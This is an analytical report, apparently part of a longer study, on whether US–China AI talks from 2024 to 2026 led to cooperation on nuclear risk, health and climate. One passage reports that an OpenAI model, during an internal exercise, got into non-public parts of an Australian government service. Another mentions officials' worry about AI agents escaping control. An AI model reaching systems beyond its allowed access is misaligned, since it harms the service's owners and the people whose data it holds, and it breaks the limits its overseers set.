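The climate case is most informative about how other countries respond to a US–China agreement. Other governments had been waiting for the two largest emitters, and acted once both had committed themselves. The same could happen in AI, where the United States and China also matter most. A precise US–China agreement on testing models or reporting accidents would be more likely to influence AI policy in India or Brazil than to change nuclear or health diplomacy.

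But the failure to spread to nuclear risk is weaker evidence about AI. Coal plants have nothing to do with missile warning, so climate negotiators had no practical reason to involve nuclear officers. AI can be part of nuclear command, so talks about it might give negotiators a reason to involve them. The climate partnership tested whether goodwill, prestige and personal trust spread between unrelated subjects, but it could hardly test functional spillover.

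AI talks are also starting with fewer advantages than the climate talks had. China wanted cleaner air and new industries for its own reasons, and in 2014 neither government thought of emissions as a source of military power. Stern and Xie had met regularly for five years before they tried for a major deal. Joint projects also kept officials from several ministries in touch between summits.

The cyber agreement is probably the closer parallel, since it dealt with a technology both militaries use and with conduct that is hard to trace. The two governments also set up a hotline for serious incidents. But the United States needed criminal charges and a threat of sanctions to get China's promise, and within just over three years it was accusing China of breaking that promise.

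## What did the US–China statement on human control of nuclear weapons change?

Unlike the climate partnership, AI diplomacy has dealt directly with nuclear weapons. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China had suspended nuclear arms control talks four months earlier, so the statement is a good test of whether AI diplomacy can produce nuclear cooperation when arms control talks have stopped.

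### From California to Lima

The idea of keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons is older than the AI talks. In a June 2023 speech on arms control, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, proposed several measures for the main nuclear powers. They included advance notice of missile tests and a requirement to keep "a human in the loop for command, control and deployment of nuclear weapons", according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. The Pentagon had already adopted a similar rule for American weapons in 2022.

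Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when they met at Woodside in November 2023. The White House said the talks would address the risks of advanced AI and improve safety. The Chinese statement was vaguer, as the Carnegie Endowment noted. Xinhua's two-sentence report, *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), didn't mention risk.

American officials had hoped to get further on nuclear weapons. But the two governments set up no formal discussions on AI in nuclear command, according to a New York Times report quoted in Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*. Biden's aides said Sullivan would keep talking to Wang Yi, China's top foreign policy official. So two senior officials who handled the whole relationship took on the nuclear question, while specialists handled the new AI talks.

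Those specialists met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the US National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, and Yang Tao, the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, according to Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). The White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists American participants from the White House and the departments of state and commerce, and Chinese officials responsible for foreign affairs, science, industry, economic planning and the internet. It lists no one from either country's defence ministry or armed forces.

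The meeting didn't go well. The Americans complained that China was misusing AI, and Beijing protested against US restrictions, according to PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*. Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, recalls in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Washington sent technical experts to explain the risks both countries faced, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about controls on chip exports. McGuire wants tighter export controls, and the presence of China's science and industry ministries suggests that its delegation was broader than he implies. But Sullivan (2026) also concedes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the meeting produced nothing significant, although he thinks it identified areas of risk that needed more work.

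Two months later, China stopped the nuclear talks. On 17 July 2024, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian announced that China would "hold off" on a new round of arms control consultations because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan, which had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024*, 2024). *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists four arms packages that Washington had approved since the only round of talks, in November 2023. Together they were worth just over $1 billion and included drones, spare parts for fighter aircraft, and loitering munitions, which circle an area before striking a target. The State Department replied that tying nuclear talks to Taiwan increased the risk of an arms race.

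Taiwan may not have been the only reason China suspended the talks. Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, points to the disappointing results of earlier official and unofficial talks between the two countries' arms control experts. If China thought the talks weren't worth having, even ending the arms sales might not have revived them. In either case, the AI meeting in May did not visibly protect the nuclear talks in July.

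That September, at an international summit in Seoul, China declined to endorse a document on military AI that also called for human control over nuclear weapons. Two months later, it accepted the principle in Lima. When a reporter asked what had changed, Sullivan replied that he couldn't speak for Beijing and said only that the two countries "did not have this agreement at Woodside" (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

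### What the presidents agreed

Biden and Xi signed no joint document, and each government published its own account of their meeting. The White House published *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) and, about three and a half hours later, a spokesperson's summary titled *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

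| Subject | US readout | First Chinese readout | Later Chinese overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use | The leaders "affirmed the need" | The leaders "stressed the need" | The leaders "affirmed the need" |
| Risks of AI systems | A need to address them | Not mentioned | A need to deal with them |
| Military AI | Develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | Not mentioned | Take "a prudent and responsible attitude" |

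The first Chinese readout put the nuclear line at the end of its paragraph on AI. Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines* suggested this might reflect China's reluctance, since earlier reports said the Americans had pushed for the agreement. But the later overview follows the American wording closely on all three points, so there is little reason to think the two governments understood the commitment differently.

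The Lima statement covers only the leader's decision to use nuclear weapons. Before that decision, satellites and radars detect a possible attack, software sorts the signals, officers judge whether the attack is real, and staff prepare options. Afterwards, the order goes out to the forces. An AI system could misread a radar signal, summarise intelligence badly or recommend targets, and a president who acted on its advice would still have kept human control over the decision.

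A false alarm in September 1983 shows why the earlier steps matter. A Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, but the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the warning was probably wrong and reported a malfunction. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, so the Lima statement would not have prevented his job from being automated.

American policy already went further than the Lima text. The Pentagon's 2022 rule requires a person to be involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision, which includes some of the work on warning and intelligence. The Lima text leaves out the informing part, either because the presidents dropped it or because China never accepted it. It also doesn't define human control, provide a way to check it, or address cyberattacks by either country on the other's command systems. Perry World House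 observes that governments have found it fairly easy to reject an algorithm that launches a weapon by itself, but the harder questions are about how militaries use AI in everyday work.

### Did AI get around the suspended talks?

In July 2024, China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States over its arms sales to Taiwan. In November, China agreed to a statement about nuclear weapons in a paragraph on AI, even though the sales had continued. In late October, the United States had approved a package worth about $2 billion, nearly twice as much as the four packages that preceded the suspension. China therefore didn't make the AI statement conditional on an end to the sales, as it had with the talks. This suggests that discussing nuclear weapons as part of AI let the two countries avoid the dispute over Taiwan.

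Discussing AI also let China avoid the subject it least wanted to discuss, the size of its nuclear arsenal. In Lima, Sullivan distinguished arms control, which concerns how many weapons each side has and where it deploys them, from risk reduction, which aims to avoid mistakes and miscalculation. China's arsenal is much smaller than America's, and Beijing has long resisted talks about numbers, but it could promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons without revealing how many it has.

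Sullivan's later account supports the idea that China made a real choice. He writes that the statement took more than a year to negotiate, though he told PBS it took "nearly a year". He says that the Chinese were sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and that China separated itself from Moscow by agreeing to language similar to what Russia had opposed in international bodies. Sullivan is assessing his own work, but the detail about Russia is specific, and China's refusal in Seoul fits his description of a reluctant partner.

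Unofficial talks between experts may also have helped. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019, according to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits five years of these discussions with laying the groundwork for the Lima statement. If that is right, an expert network on AI brought an idea into nuclear policy, which is one way cooperation might spread.

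However, Brookings ran the dialogue it was crediting, and the US government had adopted the principle by 2022 without needing to learn it from Chinese experts. The dialogue is more likely to have mattered in Beijing, where the idea still needed support. A Chinese official's account of how the idea reached the leadership would be much better evidence than anything the organisers have said.

The official AI talks probably contributed very little to the statement. No defence officials attended the Geneva meeting, which ended in mutual complaints, while Sullivan and Wang handled the nuclear question through a channel they also used for Taiwan, Ukraine and trade. The wider relationship was also improving, and in the Lima readouts the two governments welcomed renewed military contacts and work against narcotics. Biden was two months from leaving office and wanted to hand over a stable relationship.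 He and Xi might have agreed on a line about nuclear risk that November even if their AI specialists had never met.

The subject of AI seems to have contributed more to the statement than the AI talks did. It gave the two presidents a new way to present a nuclear proposal that Sullivan had already made. That is a small spillover if China would have refused the same words in an arms control meeting, which seems likely but can't be proved.

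### Was the statement too cheap to matter?

Neither government had to give up anything it was known to want. Sullivan said in Lima that he saw no "imminent risk" of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI. The United States was already committed to human control. Xi has concentrated military authority in himself and had little reason to let a computer decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In a 2021 position paper quoted in Lonergan (2026), *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, China had also warned that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and escalate conflicts.

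The statement also failed to restart the nuclear talks. Sullivan had said that the two countries were "building a foundation" for work on nuclear risk, but added that he wasn't predicting further steps. Eighteen months later, China was still refusing to discuss its growing arsenal, according to Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026). The United States had meanwhile accused China of secret nuclear tests, which China denied and the international monitoring organisation couldn't substantiate. In July 2026, China carried out another missile test in the Pacific. The promise of a nuclear dialogue at Shenzhen came two years after Lima and during a much broader thaw, which makes it harder to credit the statement.

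The Lima statement is also weak as a costly signal. Nobody would check compliance, so a government that secretly planned to automate its nuclear forces could have approved it as easily as one that didn't. Suppose that half of all possible rivals are trustworthy, and that all of the trustworthy ones and 95% of the others would make the statement. A government that hears it should then raise its estimate of the probability that its rival is trustworthy from 50% to only about 51%.

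China's departure from Russia's position is little evidence that it meant to keep its word, because annoying Russia would harm China about as much either way. It is some evidence of how much China valued the agreement, and perhaps of its independence from Russia. The United States gave up even less than China, because it was repeating its own policy.

The statement could be useful even though it required little of either government. Both countries would be in danger if either let a machine start a nuclear war, so each has good reason to believe the other when it says that it won't. Chatham House thinks the statement reduced concern that the major powers might automate launch decisions, and mattered even more because it showed that they could agree on the subject at all. The reduced concern was probably a small benefit, since few people expected them to automate those decisions. Showing that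 they could agree was a real benefit, but a limited one. McGuire calls nuclear weapons "likely a class of one", because he can think of no other military capability where both governments would willingly give up the advantages of AI. An agreement that was easy for that reason is weak evidence of whether they could reach a harder one.

### What Trump and Xi have added

When reporters in Lima asked whether Donald Trump would keep the commitment, Sullivan said he had no assurances. Over the following year, the two governments fought over tariffs, and China put severe new controls on exports of rare earths, which chipmakers need. Neither is known to have withdrawn the Lima statement. But the statement required no meetings or other action, so its survival is much less impressive than that of the US–Soviet naval talks, which both sides had to keep attending after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

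The language returned in September 2026, when Xi visited the White House. The Chinese readout, which Lonergan quotes, said that "AI must be kept under human control". The Business Times' *Under human control* (2026) reports that Xi also said publicly that both countries had a responsibility to ensure this, while Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The visit's practical results were a dialogue on AI and the AI incident channel.

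Lonergan thinks the Chinese wording echoes the Lima statement, but the new wording is about AI in general, not nuclear weapons, and "control" may mean something different in it. Lonergan notes that China's leaders see AI as a risk to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. For them, keeping AI under human control may partly mean keeping it under the party's control. An American official could agree with the wording but have a very different idea of what it required.

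The Shenzhen summit in November 2026 seemed to extend the idea to conventional warfare, although the only detailed account comes from the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. In an interview reported by AsiaOne, he described the understanding in two ways. He first said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI, or "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI). He then said both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

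A rule about any military decision could force both countries to change how they use some air defence systems, such as the American Patriot, which can already intercept missiles automatically because a person may be too slow. A rule covering only major operations would change almost nothing, since a person is likely to be involved somewhere in any decision to start a war. This narrower rule would also be weaker than the Lima statement, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it.

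China does not appear to have confirmed either version. In Xinhua's account of the summit, Xi urged both countries to keep AI under human control, which is close to what he said in September and makes no specific promise about military operations. Neither government appears to have published a text. Nine days after the summit, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

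If Bessent's first version is accurate, McGuire was wrong to think that nuclear weapons were a special case. The second version would be consistent with his argument, because it would require neither military to give up much. The second seems more likely, as Bessent was also insisting that American companies had to stay ahead of China in AI. For now, it is safer to treat Shenzhen as a sign that both presidents like the principle than as an agreement on military AI.

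### Can nuclear diplomacy build on AI?

Perry World House thinks the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons might offer more room for agreement than other parts of either field. It sees few alternatives, because the United States, Russia and China are unlikely to settle the disputes that could lead them to war, and domestic politics could block a treaty even if they negotiated one. The institute has therefore started a project to find measures on AI and nuclear weapons that Beijing, Washington and the other nuclear powers might all accept.

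AI diplomacy has less momentum than Perry World House suggests. China and the United States have spent two years restating a principle that was easy to accept from the start. Perry World House counts slow military adoption of AI in favour of agreements, but it also acknowledges that governments like to stay flexible when they first adopt a technology. Slow adoption also gives each side a reason to wait, because neither knows which uses it will later regret giving up.

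McGuire, by contrast, argues that nuclear negotiations between Washington and Moscow achieved nothing substantial until the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both sides. Within a year, they agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. China has had no comparable experience, so he expects it to keep treating arms control as a contest. He slightly overstates the history, since both superpowers had signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, which banned nuclear explosions in Antarctica and allowed inspections. But if he is broadly right, a serious AI accident would do more to reduce nuclear risk than summit statements would.

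Chatham House suggests a more modest next step. One government could explain how it thinks particular AI systems might escalate a conflict, and the other could correct its assumptions. They could also plan how to communicate in an emergency caused by an AI error. None of this would require China to discuss the size of its arsenal. But a government that explains its fears also reveals where it feels vulnerable, so both might share only what the other already knew.

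A more ambitious proposal in Breaking Defense (2025) would bring other nuclear powers into the Lima commitment and have officials work out how to implement and verify it. Britain and France should be easy to include, because they have made similar statements. Verification is much harder because, as Sullivan points out, missiles and warheads have signatures that other countries can detect, but algorithms can't be counted in the same way. An inspector who saw a person at a console still wouldn't know whether that person ever rejected the computer's advice.

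Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, published in September 2026, pairs an American and a Chinese view of what the two countries could do about acceptable uses of AI in national security. This approach could cover the warning, intelligence and targeting systems that the Lima statement left out. But Washington would worry that China's proposals limited US forces in return for promises it couldn't check, and Beijing would suspect that American proposals were an attempt to preserve the US lead in AI. By McGuire's account, Chinese military strategists believe great powers use arms control to protect their advantages.

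The two governments could begin by describing, in general terms, which steps between a first warning and a launch order always require a person, without opening any systems to inspection. This description would be hard to verify, but it would be harder to invent than the single sentence in Lima, and experts on the other side could ask questions about it. China would have to send officers who know its nuclear forces, which it has not done for an official meeting on the subject since it suspended the arms control talks in 2024.

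## Have the US–China AI talks of 2026 led to talks on other risks?

The United States and China resumed formal talks on AI in September 2026, this time with economic officials in charge. Two months later, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risk. There is little evidence beyond this timing that the AI talks led to the nuclear promise. The main accounts of the September and November summits contain nothing on pandemics or cutting emissions.

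### How the talks restarted

On 20 September, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York, according to Caixin's *中美经贸磋商在纽约举行 并就人工智能问题举行对话* (2026). This was the eighth round of trade negotiations, and much of the agenda concerned tariff cuts, new boards for trade and investment, and an extension of the trade truce. China's commerce ministry called the AI discussion the first held under the trade consultations and planned to handle follow-up work through them too, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话；第八轮经贸磋商达成了多项共识*.

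Security officials and diplomats had led the Geneva talks of 2024, so the 2026 talks began again with different people in charge.

The choice of Treasury Secretary Bessent to lead had more to do with China policy than with AI. A senior US official told Axios that it made sense because Bessent and Greer were the main people handling China, according to a summary on the Chinese news site Guancha, *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026). Bessent also had some experience of AI policy and had helped calm a dispute between the White House and Anthropic. He said he wanted to discuss shared risks and keep the two countries' AI systems from splitting apart. In public, the Chinese government was less worried. That same week, its foreign ministry rejected calls from American AI companies to slow development and warned against spreading panic.

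After the New York meeting, Bessent told CNBC that he and He Lifeng had agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency line. Bessent hoped the two sides could reach a common understanding of the main dangers, including AI agents that escape control and non-state groups that misuse the technology, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*.

Trump and Xi approved both ideas when Xi made a state visit to Washington later that week. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) explains that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" because Trump thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The White House said both countries had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese announcement, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), referred to a dialogue on artificial intelligence. The name hardly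 matters, but the mismatch is a reason for caution about any agreement that only one of the two governments has described.

### What exists so far

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the AI incident channel, which some people have compared to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Seven weeks later, the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel, what they would have to report or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

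An incident in June shows why the threshold matters. During an internal exercise at OpenAI, a model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service that holds health insurance statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as EconoTimes reported, that without shared criteria for giving notice, one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack. If a model did the same to a Chinese network, he argued, Chinese officials who discovered it before any warning arrived might take it for American espionage.

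In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. China's summary of the dialogue mentioned risks and benefits but not testing or human control, so this part of the agenda may have been mainly American.

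Both governments had promised another exchange in November, and Bessent expected it to take place in Shenzhen, but it is unclear whether it did. Trump and Xi did discuss AI there, and Bessent was in the city, but neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue or named anyone who attended one. Xinhua's account of the presidents' meeting has one sentence on AI, which mentions neither the dialogue nor the channel. AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview the next day describes the presidents' understanding on military AI but no other AI talks. The governments may have counted the presidents' own conversation about AI, which shared an hour with trade and Taiwan, as the promised exchange. It is also possible that officials met privately or that the meeting was postponed.

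The new Board of Trade has moved faster. Trump and Xi agreed to create it in May, and it held its first meeting by video on 13 November. According to Ng, China's commerce ministry expected the board's working group on agriculture to meet soon. The same officials who lead the AI dialogue can evidently set up a working body within months, though tariffs are a much more familiar subject for them.

### Why it matters that economic officials are in charge

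Cooperation on AI can spread to other risks through the people involved, who in this case are trade negotiators. Bessent and He Lifeng know each other well and have a routine. If they learn to exchange warnings about AI, the habit could help them in a banking crisis or a dispute over rare earths, since both already handle such issues. It would help less with nuclear risk, because someone who takes a call about a missile test needs to know how missile forces operate and whom to alert. Neither the US Treasury nor China's trade team has that job.

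The gap is narrower for health and climate. Under Biden, the US Treasury and China's central bank co-chaired a G20 group on finance for climate and other environmental goals, so economic officials can work on climate when their governments want them to. Bessent's interest in non-state groups could lead to talks on pandemics, because one fear about advanced AI is that it could help terrorists make a biological weapon. To discuss that seriously, the two sides would have to bring in biologists and health officials. That would be functional spillover, but there is no public sign that either government has invited them.

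One advantage of having economic officials lead the talks is that Bessent and He Lifeng are senior enough to trade concessions across subjects, which specialists on AI or disease can't do. Bessent might be able to play the role that Jake Sullivan played in the 2024 human-control statement. But Sullivan had spent years on nuclear policy, while Bessent and He Lifeng know tariffs, investment and minerals best.

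Holding the AI talks alongside trade talks also makes it easy for China to ask for advanced chips in return for cooperation on safety. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese access to chips in overseas data centres. Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced that China could buy under licence, AsiaOne reported. Beijing went ahead with the summit despite the Commerce Department's move, but it could still make progress in the AI dialogue depend on access to chips.

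The AI talks could also suffer if trade relations worsen. The trade truce expires in January, and Trump and Xi have yet to settle its future or complete their tariff cuts. They will probably discuss both at a G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If the truce collapsed and Bessent and He Lifeng stopped meeting, the AI dialogue would lose its leaders and its scheduled meetings. The US–Soviet naval talks survived worse quarrels partly because naval officers ran them separately from other diplomacy.

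### What the three presidents promised in Shenzhen

The three-way declaration of 19 November is less than a page long and has four points. The presidents promised to reform the United Nations, planned to produce more refined petroleum and warned the International Criminal Court, which has issued an arrest warrant for Putin, not to abuse its jurisdiction. In the fourth, they "reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, according to the full text published by Xinhua.

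The sentence about nuclear war predates the first US–China talks on AI. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev used it in 1985, and all five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises repeated it in January 2022. The promise of a dialogue is newer, but it has no timetable and no commitment to negotiate limits on weapons. China has always refused the three-way arms treaty that Trump wants, and the declaration does not require it to change that position.

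China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the three countries would continue to coordinate at the working level, Reuters reported, but he gave no details about nuclear weapons. Putin admitted that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it. Xi called for nuclear weapons to be "completely prohibited and thoroughly destroyed over time", according to Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026). China has long held this position, which a government can hold for decades without limiting its own arsenal.

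### Did the AI talks help to produce the nuclear promise?

The promise of nuclear talks came eight weeks after Trump and Xi agreed on the AI dialogue, so the AI talks could have led to it. But Trump had wanted three-way nuclear talks since long before then, so the AI talks could at most explain why China has now accepted a very limited dialogue.

The wording of the agreements suggests that the commitments on petroleum and proliferation grew out of earlier talks on those subjects rather than the AI talks. In Washington in September, Trump urged Xi to increase production of refined petroleum, and in Shenzhen all three countries planned to do so. Trump and Xi also agreed in September that Iran can never have a nuclear weapon. Trump raised Iran again at the start of his meeting with Xi in Shenzhen, and the three-way declaration that day included a promise to prevent proliferation. AI was also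 a major subject in September, but the declaration does not mention it. If concern about AI had led the presidents to discuss nuclear weapons, the declaration would probably have mentioned AI in nuclear command.

At the three-way meeting, Putin said Russia was ready to work with the other two countries on governing AI. If anything came of that, a summit about peace and nuclear weapons would have widened AI diplomacy, rather than AI diplomacy leading to talks on other risks.

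The two sets of talks had few people in common. He Lifeng leads on AI for China, while Wang Yi spoke about the follow-up to the three-way summit. On the American side, Bessent worked on AI and attended the Shenzhen talks, but is not known to have had a part in the nuclear promise. Russia took no part in the AI talks, so Putin must have had other reasons to sign. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London, told Reuters that Putin had gained credibility and an escape from "pariah status".

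In the main accounts of the summit, none of the three presidents credited the AI talks with leading to the nuclear dialogue. Trump spoke of the special responsibility of nuclear powers, and Xi of harmony between major powers. Leaders don't always give their real reasons, but Bessent had a good opportunity to claim some credit when he called the understanding on military AI one of the trip's major achievements. In AsiaOne's report, he does not connect it to the nuclear dialogue.

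One remark by Xi may reflect the AI talks. He told Trump and Putin that their countries should set up ways of communicating in a crisis to reduce misjudgements, which resembles the purpose of the AI incident channel. But he had a closer model in the work on military crisis communications that the United States and China had agreed to speed up in September. Telephone links between the two countries' defence ministries date from 2008, so AI need not have inspired that work either.

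AI may have helped more indirectly, by giving Trump and Xi something to announce in September, since a successful summit makes another one more attractive. But trade gave them much more to announce. Trump also had a domestic reason to want a historic meeting in November, because his party had just lost control of Congress. If Bessent and He Lifeng had never discussed AI, the three presidents would probably have signed much the same declaration.

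### What else came out of the summits

The results of the other negotiations show which kinds of cooperation the thaw has encouraged. For September, the table draws on Yonhap's account of the White House fact sheet and on CBS News' report. For November, it draws on Xinhua's account of the Trump–Xi meeting and on the text of the declaration. A dash means the subject does not appear in these sources.

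| Subject | Washington, September | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | Three-way declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Dialogue and incident channel | Call by Xi to coordinate on safety | — |
| Nuclear weapons | Agreement that Iran must never have them | — | Promise of a dialogue on nuclear risk |
| Pandemics and health | — | — | — |
| Climate | — | — | — |
| Military crisis communications | Faster work | — | — |
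| Energy | Coal purchases; US request for more refined petroleum | — | Plan for more refined petroleum |
| Crime and migration | — | Praise by Xi for work on narcotics, illegal migrants and online fraud | — |

Climate and health are missing from all three columns. American and Chinese scientists may still be working together on these subjects, since a short official summary can leave out minor projects. But the omission suggests that neither president considered climate or health important enough to announce.

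The energy deals tend to work against climate policy. China plans to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in each of 2027 and 2028. Burning 10 million tonnes releases roughly 25 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about 0.2% of China's annual emissions. The net increase is probably smaller, because much of the American coal would replace coal from other countries. More importantly, the two governments now discuss energy in terms of trade and fuel prices, whereas in 2014 they discussed it mainly in terms of emissions.

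Cooperation on narcotics centres on the chemicals used to make fentanyl. It affects health, because synthetic opioids have killed hundreds of thousands of Americans. But police and customs officers do most of this work, and other people would detect an outbreak or share virus samples.

The AI talks do not explain why US–China cooperation has recovered on narcotics but not on climate. China suspended cooperation on both in August 2022, and the outcomes probably differ because Trump wants help with drugs and not with emissions.

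### A useful start or a symbol?

Analysts who welcomed the September agreements mostly claimed only modest benefits for them. Analysts told CBS News that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that its new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, thinks cooperation on AI could begin with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, though distrust might get in the way. These are good reasons to hold the talks, but they are not predictions that the talks will spread to nuclear weapons or disease, which would require the working groups to do much more than prevent disputes from escalating.

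The editors' summary in ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) says the September meeting launched the AI dialogue but left many of the hardest questions, from Taiwan to technology, unresolved. Reactions to Shenzhen were harsher. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association welcomed the sentence on nuclear war but told Reuters that "we need much more than rhetoric". Eyal thought the most interesting part of the declaration was its attack on international courts, and saw in it a world where "the big powers dictate, the small powers suffer". If he is right, good relations among the three could even make some cooperation harder, because pandemic and climate agreements depend on institutions in which smaller countries have a say.

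The critics have the better case on the nuclear promise, at least until someone sets a date. It is too early to be sure about AI, because the dialogue is less than three months old and an incident channel can be valuable even if nobody uses it for years. A serious AI accident involving a military network or a dangerous pathogen might quickly bring other officials into the talks.

For now, trust built on other issues seems more likely to help AI talks than the reverse. George Chen, a partner at the consultancy The Asia Group, told Ng that farm trade was relatively easy to advance compared with AI and chip controls. He suggested that both sides might start with something easy, show results and build more mutual trust. On that view, soybean trade might build trust for AI talks, but AI talks would do little to build trust for talks on nuclear weapons.

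## Has AI helped or burdened nuclear treaty reviews and talks among the five nuclear powers?

The nuclear dialogue that Trump, Xi and Putin promised in Shenzhen would involve three governments. Most other governments discuss nuclear weapons mainly through the NPT, which has 191 members. So far, AI has made little difference to NPT meetings. At the treaty's review conference in spring 2026, many countries backed a call for humans to keep control of nuclear weapons. Russia objected, and the conference president removed the wording. The conference then failed for other reasons, chiefly a dispute over Iran.

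### How a treaty review works

Under the NPT, which came into force in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In return, they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and the five nuclear-weapon states promise, in Article VI, to pursue disarmament. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that countries without nuclear weapons aren't diverting civilian material to weapons.

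About every five years, the members hold a four-week conference to judge how well they have kept this bargain and try to agree on what to do next. They hold preparatory meetings in the three years before each conference. Committees divide up the subjects, and AI in nuclear command belongs with the first committee, which covers disarmament and international security, according to the agenda reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026).

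The members try to adopt a final document by consensus, meaning that nobody objects. The rules allow a two-thirds vote as a last resort, but the members have never adopted a final document that way. A disarmament promise that the nuclear powers had voted against would be worth very little. In practice, one government can therefore block the whole document, including paragraphs that everyone supports. The United States did so in 2015 over a proposed conference on banning weapons of mass destruction from the Middle East. Russia did so in 2022 over references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*).

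The P5 process is private and separate from the NPT reviews, and has been under way since 2007, according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*. The five nuclear-weapon states take turns coordinating it and use it partly to prepare for the reviews. It can't decide anything for the treaty's other members. But any statement in a review about the five states' forces needs the consent of all five, so an agreement among them on AI would remove the biggest obstacle to a wider agreement.

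### How human control entered the treaty talks

In a working paper for the 2022 review conference, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Pentagon adopted much the same rule for American weapons that year. The paper came a year before the first international AI summit and almost two years before the first official US–China talks on AI, so AI diplomacy can't have produced it. China and Russia didn't make the promise. China first accepted a similar but narrower principle in the human-control statement of November 2024.

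The preparatory meetings that followed were poor places to develop the idea. In 2023, Iran, backed by Russia and Syria, stopped the members from listing the chair's summary among the meeting's documents. In 2024, they listed the summary, but Russia insisted on a footnote that it did not reflect consensus. In 2025, they adopted no recommendations for the conference, according to the April issue of Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review* (2026), a newsletter by disarmament campaigners.

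Alvira (2025), in *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process*, described discussion of AI at recent NPT meetings as "vague and overarching". Alvira expected resistance to any discussion of AI in nuclear command and suggested focusing on less sensitive uses, such as helping with IAEA inspections. Software that sorts through camera footage or satellite images could save inspectors a lot of time, and few governments would object to it. But the worst inspection disputes are about access. The United States complained at the 2026 conference that Iran was refusing to let inspectors in, and software can't analyse samples that inspectors aren't allowed to collect.

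In autumn 2025, Mexico instead took a resolution to the UN General Assembly, where the nuclear powers couldn't block it because the Assembly decides by majority vote. The resolution pressed nuclear-armed states to maintain human control over nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), according to *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026). It passed despite opposition from Russia and the other nuclear-weapon states, according to the newsletter writer strategicsimplicity (2026) in *Messages from Moscow*. Such resolutions are not binding.

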